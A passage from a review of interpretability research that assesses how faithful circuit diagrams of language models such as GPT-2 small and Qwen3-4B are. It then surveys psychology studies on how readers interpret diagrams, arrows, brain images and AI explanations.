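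Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement value partly defines the task. An average over similar sentences still carries the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting the other components to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that a name is needed. Both choices are valid, but they require different diagrams.

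The researchers confirmed this on a tiny model whose program was known in advance. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's values with those from another input therefore makes it look unnecessary, while setting them to zero makes it look essential. Three automatic methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" by the same kind of replacement that the methods used.

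### Worst cases, strict tests and new wordings

An average score can also hide the inputs on which a circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) paired each of 1,000 test sentences with each of 1,000 sentences that supplied the replacement values, making a million pairs. For each pair they calculated the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two assign identical probabilities to every token. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 on the worst pair.

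In the worst-case prompt, Tiffany and Sean went to the house and Sean gave a basketball to someone. GPT-2 small continued with "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them". The replacement values came from a sentence in which Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink to someone, where "them" is a natural continuation. Information from that sentence had apparently affected the circuit's output. The circuit's top prediction was also "them" in seven of the next nine worst cases.

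The researchers noticed that many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs fit this pattern, but four of those use the same sentence about Erica, Justin and a kiss. The list alone is therefore weak evidence, though the researchers report further support for the idea.

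These tests were harsher than the original ones because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the two sentences differ in place and object, not only in names. They argue that this shouldn't matter, since nothing in the published explanation depends on the place or object. That is a fair test of the explanation, but it makes the average of 5.15 a poor measure of how the circuit does under the conditions it was designed for. The circuit for the "greater than" task held up better on the same kind of test. Its divergence averaged 2.09 and never exceeded 5.31, and its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

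Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal idea of a circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: after someone removes the circuit, the performance of what is left should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from an irrelevant path added at random.

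Two circuits that programmers had written into small models passed all three tests. The indirect object and "greater than" circuits failed all three. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only the minimality test.

The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail because it would never outscore the model, yet it would be an excellent description for most purposes. Failing the test rules out the claim that a circuit contains the whole mechanism and nothing else, but Shi and colleagues still found that the published circuits were far from random selections of the model's parts.

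Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a single circuit could cover a task. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject but keeping the underlying problem the same. For example, a sentence might mention three people instead of two, or use letters in place of names. They used an automatic method to extract a new circuit for each variant, then tested that circuit on the other variants.

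| Result for a pair of variants | Indirect object task | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 3 | 43 |
| Only one of the circuits does | 14 | 86 |
| Neither does | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 21 | 136 |

The totals cover GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of indirect object variants transferred in both directions. These were new circuits, so the result doesn't test the 26 heads directly. Some of the failures may also be small, since the researchers counted any shortfall larger than measurement noise. A circuit that transfers in only one direction may include the other variant's mechanism plus something extra. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume a diagram applies to wordings that nobody has tested.

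Rai and colleagues also showed that a high-scoring circuit can be a mixture of mechanisms. They scored circuits containing 5% of Llama's connections by the share of the logit difference each recovered. A circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box. When they extracted one circuit from an even mixture of the two tasks, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Most of its connections came from the circuits for the separate tasks. A reader who saw only the combined circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model solves both problems in the same way.

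The broad account of the indirect object circuit still holds after these tests: GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, and particular heads use that signal to favour the other name. But the tests contradict the claims that these heads account for the behaviour on each individual sentence and that the 87% figure is independent of the test used.

### Different circuits for the same task

Even a circuit that passes its test may not be the only one that can. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives on purpose. They gave every connection in GPT-2 small a switch and trained the switches to minimise

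loss = task error + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × incompleteness + λ₃ × overlap

The incompleteness term is high when the rest of the model can still do the task. The overlap term penalises connections that an earlier circuit already uses, and the λ values set how much each term counts.

For the indirect object task, Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both reached 100% accuracy, and in each case the rest of the model scored about 46%, close to guessing. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. Two random selections of the same sizes from the roughly 32,500 possible connections would share about 46, so the overlap is very small but about twice what chance would produce.

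The meaning of "100%" depends on the test. The researchers used zero ablation, in which connections outside the circuit contribute nothing, so the circuit gets no help from average values. But the scoring was lenient. An answer counts as correct if "Mary" is more probable than "John", even if both are very unlikely and the circuit would actually continue with something else. Wang and colleagues measured the size of the preference, so this 100% is not an improvement on their 87%.

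Circuits from different runs overlap much more when they must reproduce more of the model's behavior. With another automatic method, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their connections when the circuits only had to get the names right, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Overlap also depends on the replacement values. With a third method, the circuits from all runs had 174 connections in common out of 608 when the replacement values came from other sentences, but 302 out of 6,951 under zero ablation. Some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from tests that many different circuits can pass, though the 34% overlap shows that the stricter test doesn't single out one circuit either.

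The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three connections and an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, one that works against the correct answer.

A plausible explanation is that the three-connection circuit gives the head information about what to copy, but none about where to attend. The head would then spread its attention almost evenly over the sentence and lower the score of every name in it. "John" occurs twice, so its score would fall more, leaving "Mary", the correct answer, with the higher score. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. If this explanation is right, the three-connection circuit gets the answer by a method that the full model doesn't rely on, and a diagram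 of it would be simple and accurate on most sentences but wrong about how GPT-2 small does the task.

Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing two or more cut it to about 31%. When the researchers banned all three, they could no longer find a circuit that did the whole task well, although they could find good ones for each of the two orders in which the names can appear.

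The researchers conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to do the task. The evidence supports this if "valid" means that the circuit can do the task when isolated. It is weaker evidence that the model runs many separate mechanisms side by side in normal use, because isolating a circuit changes the inputs its parts receive.

Circuits that look different may also carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a simple copying task, in which a model that has seen a sequence such as A B C D must produce D when A B C appears again. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits, from three runs of each combination of five Pythia models and five token sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control).

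The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, as if the model had a specialised mechanism for each. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare and common tokens also didn't disrupt the computation. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In those models, the circuits for the two rules differed both in their connections and in what they did.

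These results don't refute those of Chen and colleagues, who studied other tasks, used a looser test and penalised overlap. One finding by Chen and colleagues is even consistent with them, which is that as few as 11 connections shared by many of their indirect object circuits still gave over 90% accuracy. Two different diagrams are therefore poor evidence of two mechanisms until someone has tested each circuit on the other's inputs.

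Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the circuit leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. Such a score gives some evidence about the boxes in a diagram but very little about whether it has the right arrows.

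### Circuits small enough to draw whole

One response to these problems is to train models whose circuits need little simplification. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit connects to few others. After the researchers pruned a model for one narrow task, the remaining circuit could be small enough to draw almost whole, with much less need to group nodes or leave out arrows.

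A 2026 replication by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program confirmed much of this. On a simplified version of the indirect object task, and on choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model with the same error. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

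The researcher then replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense version, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model had learned to do this, yet pruning found a circuit that did it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task, which is some reassurance that pruning finds real mechanisms more easily. But since pruning can find a small circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, finding one doesn't establish that the circuit existed before pruning.

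Other checks showed how pruning can change a mechanism. In the original model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence back to the name, as the task requires. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word. The head still worked because the only remaining units that fed it were active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. A diagram of the pruned circuit would leave out the step in which the original model finds the name.

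Individual nodes also played different roles in the pruned circuits than in the original models. One node in a pruned circuit responded to the gender of the first name and adjusted the score of "him" accordingly. In the original model, its activity at the end of the sentence didn't depend on the first name. Another node detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the original. Labels that correctly described these nodes in the pruned circuits would have been wrong about the original models.

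The outcome also depended on chance. In the simplified indirect object task, the pronoun must match the gender of the first of two people. The researcher pruned using only sentences with people of different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. That shortcut always fails when both people have the same gender, while the full model was right on 81% of such sentences. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached a low enough error to count. Many of these produced circuits that used only the shortcut and so got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

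These results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. Sparse models still tended to have smaller circuits on most of the tasks, but a circuit could be small, readable and accurate without showing what the model does. The replication set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues had used average values. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits would have had about 100 nodes.

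The researcher expects attribution graphs to be less prone to this problem, because they are pruned by keeping the most influential nodes, not by searching for whatever combination gives the right answer. This is reasonable, but the replication did not test it.

### The "rabbit" diagram in later studies

Attribution graphs raise a separate question about scope. Researchers have pursued it furthest for the diagram of Claude 3.5 Haiku planning to end a line with "rabbit". The interventions at the line break were good evidence of planning in that couplet. Other researchers couldn't repeat them because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so they looked for planning in open models.

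In 2025, Nainani and colleagues set out criteria for telling planning from improvisation and applied them to Gemma-2-2B. On the poem task, the model improvised, selecting a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the problems were similar. Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about planning in 2026 with a simpler method. They added a vector to a model's activity at the end of the first line to push it towards a different rhyme. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, in models with as few as a billion parameters.

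Gemma-2-2B is larger than that, so the two conclusions seem to conflict, but they may concern different things. A model could select a sound, such as "-ight", before it selects a word, and a vector for the sound would still affect what it writes. Hanna and Ameisen's 2026 study of planning and scale, which used the Qwen3 models, applied a stricter test. It required an internal representation of a future word that both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text before it. For example, a model that plans to say "accountant" should choose "an" rather than "a". Larger models did this more reliably. On rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

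The claim that a language model can prepare a rhyme before reaching it has therefore held up, both in the original model and in others. The diagram does not show how language models in general write poems, and Lindsey and colleagues had not claimed that it did.

### A circuit for learning from examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes one of the most heavily tested circuits so far. It concerns prompts that contain several labelled sentences followed by an unlabelled one. Pleasant sentences might be labelled "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to infer their meaning from the prompt. The researchers studied three models with three to four billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-4B.

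In the diagram, "writer" heads store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and "copier" heads turn what the readers collect into an answer. "Brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favour. A signal called the gate makes the readers attend to the labels when any label has appeared more than once.

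The main test of the circuit keeps the named heads and the late MLPs, and replaces the output of every other head at the end of the prompt. The researchers measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one:

| Heads kept in Qwen3-4B | Change in margin, labels like "foo" | Change in margin, rarer invented words |
|---|---|---|
| All (margin of the intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
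| 79 named heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| Random heads, about as many | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |

Gao and Gao summarise the second row as keeping about 60% of the margin, but the table's figures give 49% for one kind of label and 59% for the other. Random heads kept almost none of it, so the named heads clearly matter. The test covers only the last position in the prompt. The whole model ran as usual at every other position, including the labels, where the writers act, so the evidence for that part of the diagram comes from other experiments.

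The 189-head circuit has more than double the intact model's margin. The researchers explain that many of the heads they removed suppress the behaviour. The 189 heads are therefore enough to produce the behaviour, but judged by the size of the gap between circuit and model, as Wang and colleagues judged theirs, the larger circuit is further from the model than the smaller one (0.89 against 0.28 for labels like "foo"). A score above 100% shows that the circuit is incomplete, because the excess measures the suppression it leaves out.

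The choice of replacement values mattered as much as it had for Miller and colleagues. When the researchers used averages over ordinary text, their initial set of 67 named heads retained nothing and did no better than random heads. The test became informative only when the values came from prompts with the same pair of labels. The researchers report that an early version mixed up the pairs, which shifted results by up to 1, more than the margin for labels like "foo".

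They also tested the arrows, which many circuit studies don't do. The diagram shows the readers passing their output to the copiers. In Qwen3-4B, only a quarter to a third of the readers' effect on the answer went through the copiers. About 40% went through the late MLPs, and the rest went straight to the output. In Llama-3.2-3B, blocking the late heads and MLPs removed none of the effect, so the reader-to-copier arrow appears to describe only some models.

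The boxes represent large groups in which hardly any head matters on its own. Disabling 20 readers together lowered the margin by 0.74, while the most important reader alone accounted for 0.09. This supports drawing the readers as one box, but it also makes the list of heads inside it somewhat arbitrary. When the researchers switched from invented labels to meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", they had to expand the circuit from 79 heads to 189.

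The division of labour between writers, readers and brakes held up in tests on new prompts and in all three models. A more precise claim, a formula for how much attention each reader gives to the matching labels, failed on prompts with 18 examples. The researchers had fitted the formula to prompts with 12 examples, and it also worked on prompts with a single example per class. They had decided in advance that the median error of its predictions for 18 examples should be below 0.07, but it was 0.15 in Qwen3-4B and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B, because each reader divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among however many matching labels there are.

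## What experiments show about how readers take clean diagrams

No published experiment appears to have shown readers a circuit schematic or an attribution graph and then measured what they believed about the model. How often these diagrams mislead people therefore seems to be untested. It depends on the readers as well as the diagrams, because readers can believe too much after seeing an accurate diagram, and a wrong one does little harm if they treat it as provisional.

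Barez and colleagues recommend showing people an explanation, asking them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanation. They also suggest asking people to find the cause of a model's errors with and without the explanation. They warn that such studies are usually expensive, and that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be hard for experts in other fields to understand.

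Some researchers have run evaluations without human readers because human judges would be too slow. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tests whether an automated system can reproduce the explanations that people gave in six published circuit studies. A high score means that the system agrees with the published account, so the test can't show whether that account misleads its readers.

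The available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from studies of other kinds of figure, which measure different outcomes:

- Liking: readers find the figure clear, attractive or well made.
- Felt understanding: readers think they know how the thing works.
- False belief: readers accept a claim that the evidence does not support.

Someone can like the Dallas diagram and feel sure of understanding it without believing anything false. The evidence on schematics best supports the worry that they make readers feel sure they understand. It also supports a narrow worry that readers form false beliefs by attaching a definite meaning to details the authors drew for convenience. Much less evidence supports the popular idea that a scientific-looking figure makes people accept whatever the text beside it claims.

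### How researchers read neural network diagrams

The most relevant study concerns diagrams of how AI systems are built. These show a network's layers and the data passing between them, not the steps behind one output, but they look much like circuit schematics and have many of the same readers. For *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems*, Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2020) interviewed five PhD students, four postdoctoral researchers and three data scientists. Eight of the twelve specialised in language processing, and all had recently read at least one paper from a leading conference. In interviews of about an hour, participants commented on six diagrams from 2019 conference papers, shown without the accompanying text.

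Some of the diagrams showed a vector, which is a list of numbers, as a short row of circles. The participants disagreed about whether four circles meant the vector had four numbers. Of the ten who commented, five thought the number of circles had no significance. Two took it literally, and one of them explained, "If you have four, it means you have four." The other three didn't know or would have checked the paper.

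Readers of a circuit schematic face the same problem with the number of boxes. The Dallas diagram has six because of how the researchers grouped the features. If experienced readers can't agree on whether four circles mean four numbers, some readers will probably take six boxes to mean that the model has six parts for the task.

Visual differences can also suggest differences that don't exist. One participant disliked inconsistent colours because they made things that were probably the same seem different. Similarly, a schematic could show two boxes with a clear gap between them even though many of the features inside would fit either box almost equally well.

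The participants noticed many missing details, including legends, inputs and outputs, definitions of scores and explanations of colours. Nine of them complained about unexplained symbols. But readers may assume that a network includes a customary step even when the diagram doesn't show it, such as the "pooling" step in many image networks, so Marshall and colleagues advise authors whose network lacks such a step to consider mentioning its absence where it matters.

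Readers may differ in whether they take a clean diagram to be complete. An interpretability researcher may well assume that a schematic omits "boring" features, while a newcomer has no such expectation and is more likely to think the diagram shows everything. Expertise helps less with unexpected omissions. A reader who knows that diagrams leave out routine features can't infer from this that the model also has a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

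The interviews don't support including every detail in a diagram. Nine participants wanted a system diagram to provide an overview, and ten thought details such as training settings were unnecessary. One complained that it was impossible to tell what was important in a diagram "because everything is on there". Eight wanted several diagrams, usually an overview and one or more detailed views of particular components.

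Three participants said they look at a paper's diagram before reading the text because they are short of time, and one of them looks at it before the abstract. Another reads the surrounding paragraph only when a diagram is hard to follow. A clear diagram could mislead these readers more than a confusing one if an important qualification, such as the Dallas shortcut, appears only in the text.

The participants agreed little about which diagrams they liked. Ten liked the most popular example and two liked the least popular, but overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.094, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so there is no reason to assume that readers share a preference for any one style. One participant liked a diagram because it came from a similar field and was easy to understand. In that answer, liking the diagram is hard to separate from feeling able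 to understand it.

Marshall and colleagues did not check whether anyone's interpretation was correct. They already knew all twelve participants and asked about their reading habits without observing them, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each reading is among AI researchers. But a few experts are enough to show that the same row of circles can lead qualified readers to incompatible conclusions.

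### What readers take arrows to mean

Arrows in a diagram encourage people to describe how something works. In *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, Heiser and Tversky (2006) asked Stanford psychology students to describe a diagram of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system. About half of the 67 students who completed the task saw arrows marking the order of operation, and the rest saw the same diagrams without arrows.

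Two coders split each description into single statements and classified them as structural, such as "the brake fluid is liquid", or functional, such as "the brake fluid travels down the tube". Students who saw arrows averaged 2.24 functional statements and 0.52 structural ones, while those who saw no arrows averaged 1.26 and 1.65. These differences are about 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large.

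A second experiment reversed the task. Students read a description of one of the three devices and drew a diagram of it. Of the 93 who read a functional description, 67% used arrows to show how the device operates, compared with 16% of the 103 who read a structural one. People therefore give arrows roughly the same meaning when they draw diagrams as when they read them.

Heiser and Tversky counted both motion and causes as functional. When the coders tried to separate the two, they found no further differences between the groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that arrows make people think about how a device operates, but weaker evidence that they make people infer causes. The arrows also didn't mislead the students, because the parts of a brake do act in the order shown.

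A reader of the Dallas diagram will probably read its arrows as a similar sequence, in which "Dallas" activates "Texas" and "Texas" then activates "Austin". Much of this is right, since the arrows stand for effects that the researchers calculated and partly tested. The students' task didn't test whether people draw further conclusions that matter for a schematic, such as that the route shown is the only one or that each box acts as a single unit. People who read the arrows as a sequence don't necessarily draw these conclusions, but a sequence with no visible branches gives them no reason to doubt them.

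Arrows also mean different things in different figures. Wright, Cardenas and colleagues (2017), in *Arrows in Biology*, examined 1,214 figures in an introductory biology textbook and found arrows in 632 of them, or 52%. The arrows represented many different concepts and processes, and their style had little correlation with their meaning. The researchers looked more closely at 230 arrows in a second textbook and found the same inconsistency. Undergraduates they interviewed found selected figures confusing and did not readily get the intended information.

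Wright and colleagues also ran an online survey that asked people what they thought different styles of arrow meant when shown without context. People recognised a meaning for few of the styles, and illustrators did not always use those styles in the expected way. The researchers conclude that some styles confused students or gave them incorrect ideas about the biology.

UW–Madison's *New study identifies problems with diagrams commonly used by chemistry teachers* reports research by Martina Rau, who found that undergraduate chemistry students often misinterpreted arrows in diagrams of subjects such as atomic structure. Instructors often assumed that students understood the diagrams and didn't explain them further.

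Circuit diagrams have the same inconsistency. In the indirect object diagram, an arrow stands for an effect between parts of the model itself, while in the Dallas diagram it stands for an effect calculated in a replacement model. A reader who learned the notation from one paper could easily misread a diagram in another.

None of this makes arrows a bad choice. In *Creating visual explanations improves learning*, 92% of the diagrams students drew to explain chemical bonding contained arrows, and students who used arrows tended to do better on a later test. The correlation was 0.293, so arrows account for about 9% of the variation in scores. Students who already understood the subject may have drawn more arrows, and drawing a diagram is a different activity from reading one. But the result gives no reason to think removing arrows from schematics would help.

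### The feeling of understanding

People often think they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, a term from experiments that Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
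2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding higher before they wrote explanations than after. They overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers have reported the same illusion of understanding in children and experts as well as adult novices, so readers who work in AI may have it too.

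One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* distinguishes knowing how to operate a device from knowing how its parts interact to produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how it uses radio waves. People who can connect one may therefore feel they know how it works. The paper reports that people feel they understand less when the question is explicitly about the mechanism.

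The Dallas diagram can cause a similar confusion. Within seconds, a reader can say that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. That usefully describes the steps but not how the model carries them out. The Texas features presumably also support words such as "Houston", and a reader who tried to explain why "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "Austin" instead would soon have nothing more to say.

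Explanations of AI systems can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Chromik and colleagues gave people seemingly understandable explanations of a model's behaviour. The participants felt that they understood the model but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. This is the finding on felt understanding most relevant to schematics, because it concerns an AI model's behaviour and tests whether people actually understood it.

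Many studies don't test what readers actually understood. The experiment in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) used seven scenarios with charts of how AI systems reach their outputs, including a heat map for job prediction and a plot of the factors behind a credit risk. Each participant saw the charts both with and without an explanation written by a language model. The experiment measured perceived understanding and perceived trust. Higher ratings could mean that people had learned something, that they had become overconfident, or both. A survey in which readers said that a schematic had helped them understand a model would be equally ambiguous.

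An objection from Daniel Heck limits what can be concluded about schematics. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026), he responds to the suggestion that scientists in general suffer from illusions of understanding by arguing that scientific explanations are always incomplete and that scientists can treat them as provisional. By this reasoning, a reader who learns from a diagram and knows that it is simplified has an incomplete understanding but no illusion. The illusion arises when readers think the explanation goes deeper than it does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that trust in an authoritative source could encourage this, and a diagram from the company that built the model may well have that authority.

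The other objection is that diagrams may not be what makes readers overconfident. Rozenblit and Keil's participants overestimated their knowledge of zips before they had seen any explanation of one. A reader might feel just as confident after reading the sentence "the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin". To show that the diagram causes the overconfidence, researchers would have to compare readers who saw it with readers who got the same information in words. Chromik and colleagues' result doesn't include that comparison for circuit diagrams.

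### Brain images and drug charts

Psychologists have tested how figures other than circuit diagrams affect readers' judgment, with conflicting results. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) gave 156 undergraduates three short articles about invented brain research, each containing a reasoning error. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities activate the same part of the brain. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text alone, then rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning in each made sense.

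The students gave articles with a brain image the highest ratings for reasoning, but rated those with a bar graph no higher than text alone. They thought articles with either figure were better written, rating them 2.92 with a brain image and 2.90 with a bar graph, against 2.77 for text alone. The bar graph therefore made people like the article more without making its faulty argument more convincing. Asking only about the writing would not have shown this difference.

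In a second experiment, 128 students rated articles with an ordinary brain image slightly higher than articles with a more abstract map of brain activity. The result (t = 1.85) is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. In a third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans and agreed more with its conclusion when it came with a brain image. McCabe and Castel report effects of 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations for the three experiments and describe them as small to medium.

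Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, set out to build on this finding but had trouble reproducing it. They then repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people, including online workers, students, school pupils and members of the public. Combined with the original data, the results showed an increase of 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

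Aner Tal's *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015) describes experiments that he and Brian Wansink ran on claims about a new drug. Participants read that the drug had reduced the occurrence of colds from 87% to 47%, and some also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Those who saw the chart rated the drug as more effective. In the first experiment, 97% of them said it would reduce illness, compared with 68% of those who read only the text. That experiment had 61 participants, so the percentages represent about 28 of 29 people and 21 of 31.

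Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four replications on two crowdsourcing platforms. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The entry *Blinded with science* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists this as the only recorded attempt to repeat the original study and classes it as failed.

| Study | People | Figure added to the text | Rating scale | Change with the figure |
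|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe and Castel, third experiment | 108 | Brain image | 1 to 4 | +0.26 |
| Michael and colleagues, ten replications plus the original | 1,971 + 108 | Brain image | 1 to 4 | +0.07 |
| Tal and Wansink, first experiment | 61 | Bar chart | 1 to 9 | +0.71 |
| Tal and Wansink, second experiment | 56 | Bar chart | 1 to 9 | +1.09 |
| Dragicevic and Jansen, four replications | 623 | Bar chart | – | No increase, sometimes a decrease |

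The large studies found much smaller effects than the early ones, or none, so the early experiments do not prove that a neat diagram makes people believe weak science. Figures may still persuade people under particular conditions. KNKX (2013), reporting on work by Schweitzer and colleagues, suggests that brain images may matter when they are prominent and readers have no better way to judge the research.

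The drug experiments are also a poor test of false belief. If a drug reduces colds from 87% to 47%, it is reasonable to conclude that it works, so people who became more confident after seeing the chart were not necessarily wrong. Dragicevic and Jansen tested whether the chart had instead helped people assess the numbers. They conclude that it probably improved understanding, though only very slightly, and that this effect was clearly larger than any effect on persuasion. In Tal and Wansink's second experiment, by contrast, people with and without a chart remembered the reported reduction about equally well.

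Words had a clearer effect than pictures. Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations of psychological findings. In five replications with 797 people, the neuroscience again made the explanations more satisfying. Combined with the original data, the increase was 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.57. Satisfaction is closer to liking or felt understanding than to belief, but this result is still a reason to examine a schematic's labels at least as carefully as the drawing. A phrase such as "multi-hop reasoning" could make an account more satisfying without adding evidence.

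Circuit schematics could be more influential than brain images because they are easier to understand. Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain image may be no more helpful than an ink blot to someone who doesn't know what the frontal lobes do. They say that pictures that clarify a complex idea, such as how a bicycle pump works, do help people understand and remember it. They add that people often treat ease of understanding as a sign of truth. A schematic with boxes labelled "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" is much more like the picture of the bicycle pump. If it misleads anyone, that is probably because it is easy to follow, not because it looks scientific.

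The experiments tested whether figures that repeated the text made people agree with it more. A schematic can also mislead in a different way, by suggesting a claim that the text never makes or even contradicts, such as that the route through Texas is the only one. Failed replications of the persuasion effect are not evidence against that kind of error. The disagreements about circles and arrows are more relevant to it.

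### Measuring false belief directly

Some experiments on AI explanations do measure whether people accept something untrue. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge whether a language model's answers were correct and gave them a personal stake in judging well. It defines false trust as

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

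If someone accepts 20 answers and 8 are wrong, their false trust is 40%. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust equal to the model's error rate, so groups can be compared fairly on this measure only if they all see wrong answers equally often.

In an experiment with 25 people in each condition, false trust was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave both the merits and the weaknesses. Most schematics are similarly one-sided, showing the components that support the authors' account and leaving out most of what complicates it. The comparison is loose, though, because the participants were judging answers to questions, while a schematic's readers are judging a mechanism.

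Explanations can also protect people from error when they are easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gave participants mazes for which an AI system proposed an exit. Some saw the proposed path highlighted on the maze, while others got written directions such as "left, left, up". Anyone can see whether a highlighted path runs through a wall. Readers of a circuit schematic have nothing comparable to check it against unless the authors also publish the underlying graph or the results of interventions.

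Researchers could run a similar test on the Dallas diagram. Two groups would read the same text, including its mention of the shortcut, but only one would see the schematic. Both groups would rate how clear the material was and how well they understood the model. They would then say whether "Dallas" could still make "Austin" more likely with the Texas features held fixed. The graph implies that it could, because it contains a direct path. If the group with the schematic gave higher ratings but more often answered no, the diagram would have made the material seem clearer and the model feel better understood while leading more readers to a false belief.

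A smaller effect would require a larger study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about 100 people per group. For a difference of 0.1, about what Michael and colleagues found for brain images, they would need almost 1,600 per group. They could recruit that many general readers online, but finding as many interpretability researchers would be very hard, so an experiment on specialists could probably detect only the larger effects.

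## How much a simplified diagram may leave out

Every readable diagram leaves out most of the model, so an omission matters only if it changes the answer to the question the diagram is meant to settle. Philosophers of science have tried for more than twenty years to say when that happens, mostly using examples from biology, and causality researchers have turned part of the answer into a formal test.

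### Schemas and sketches

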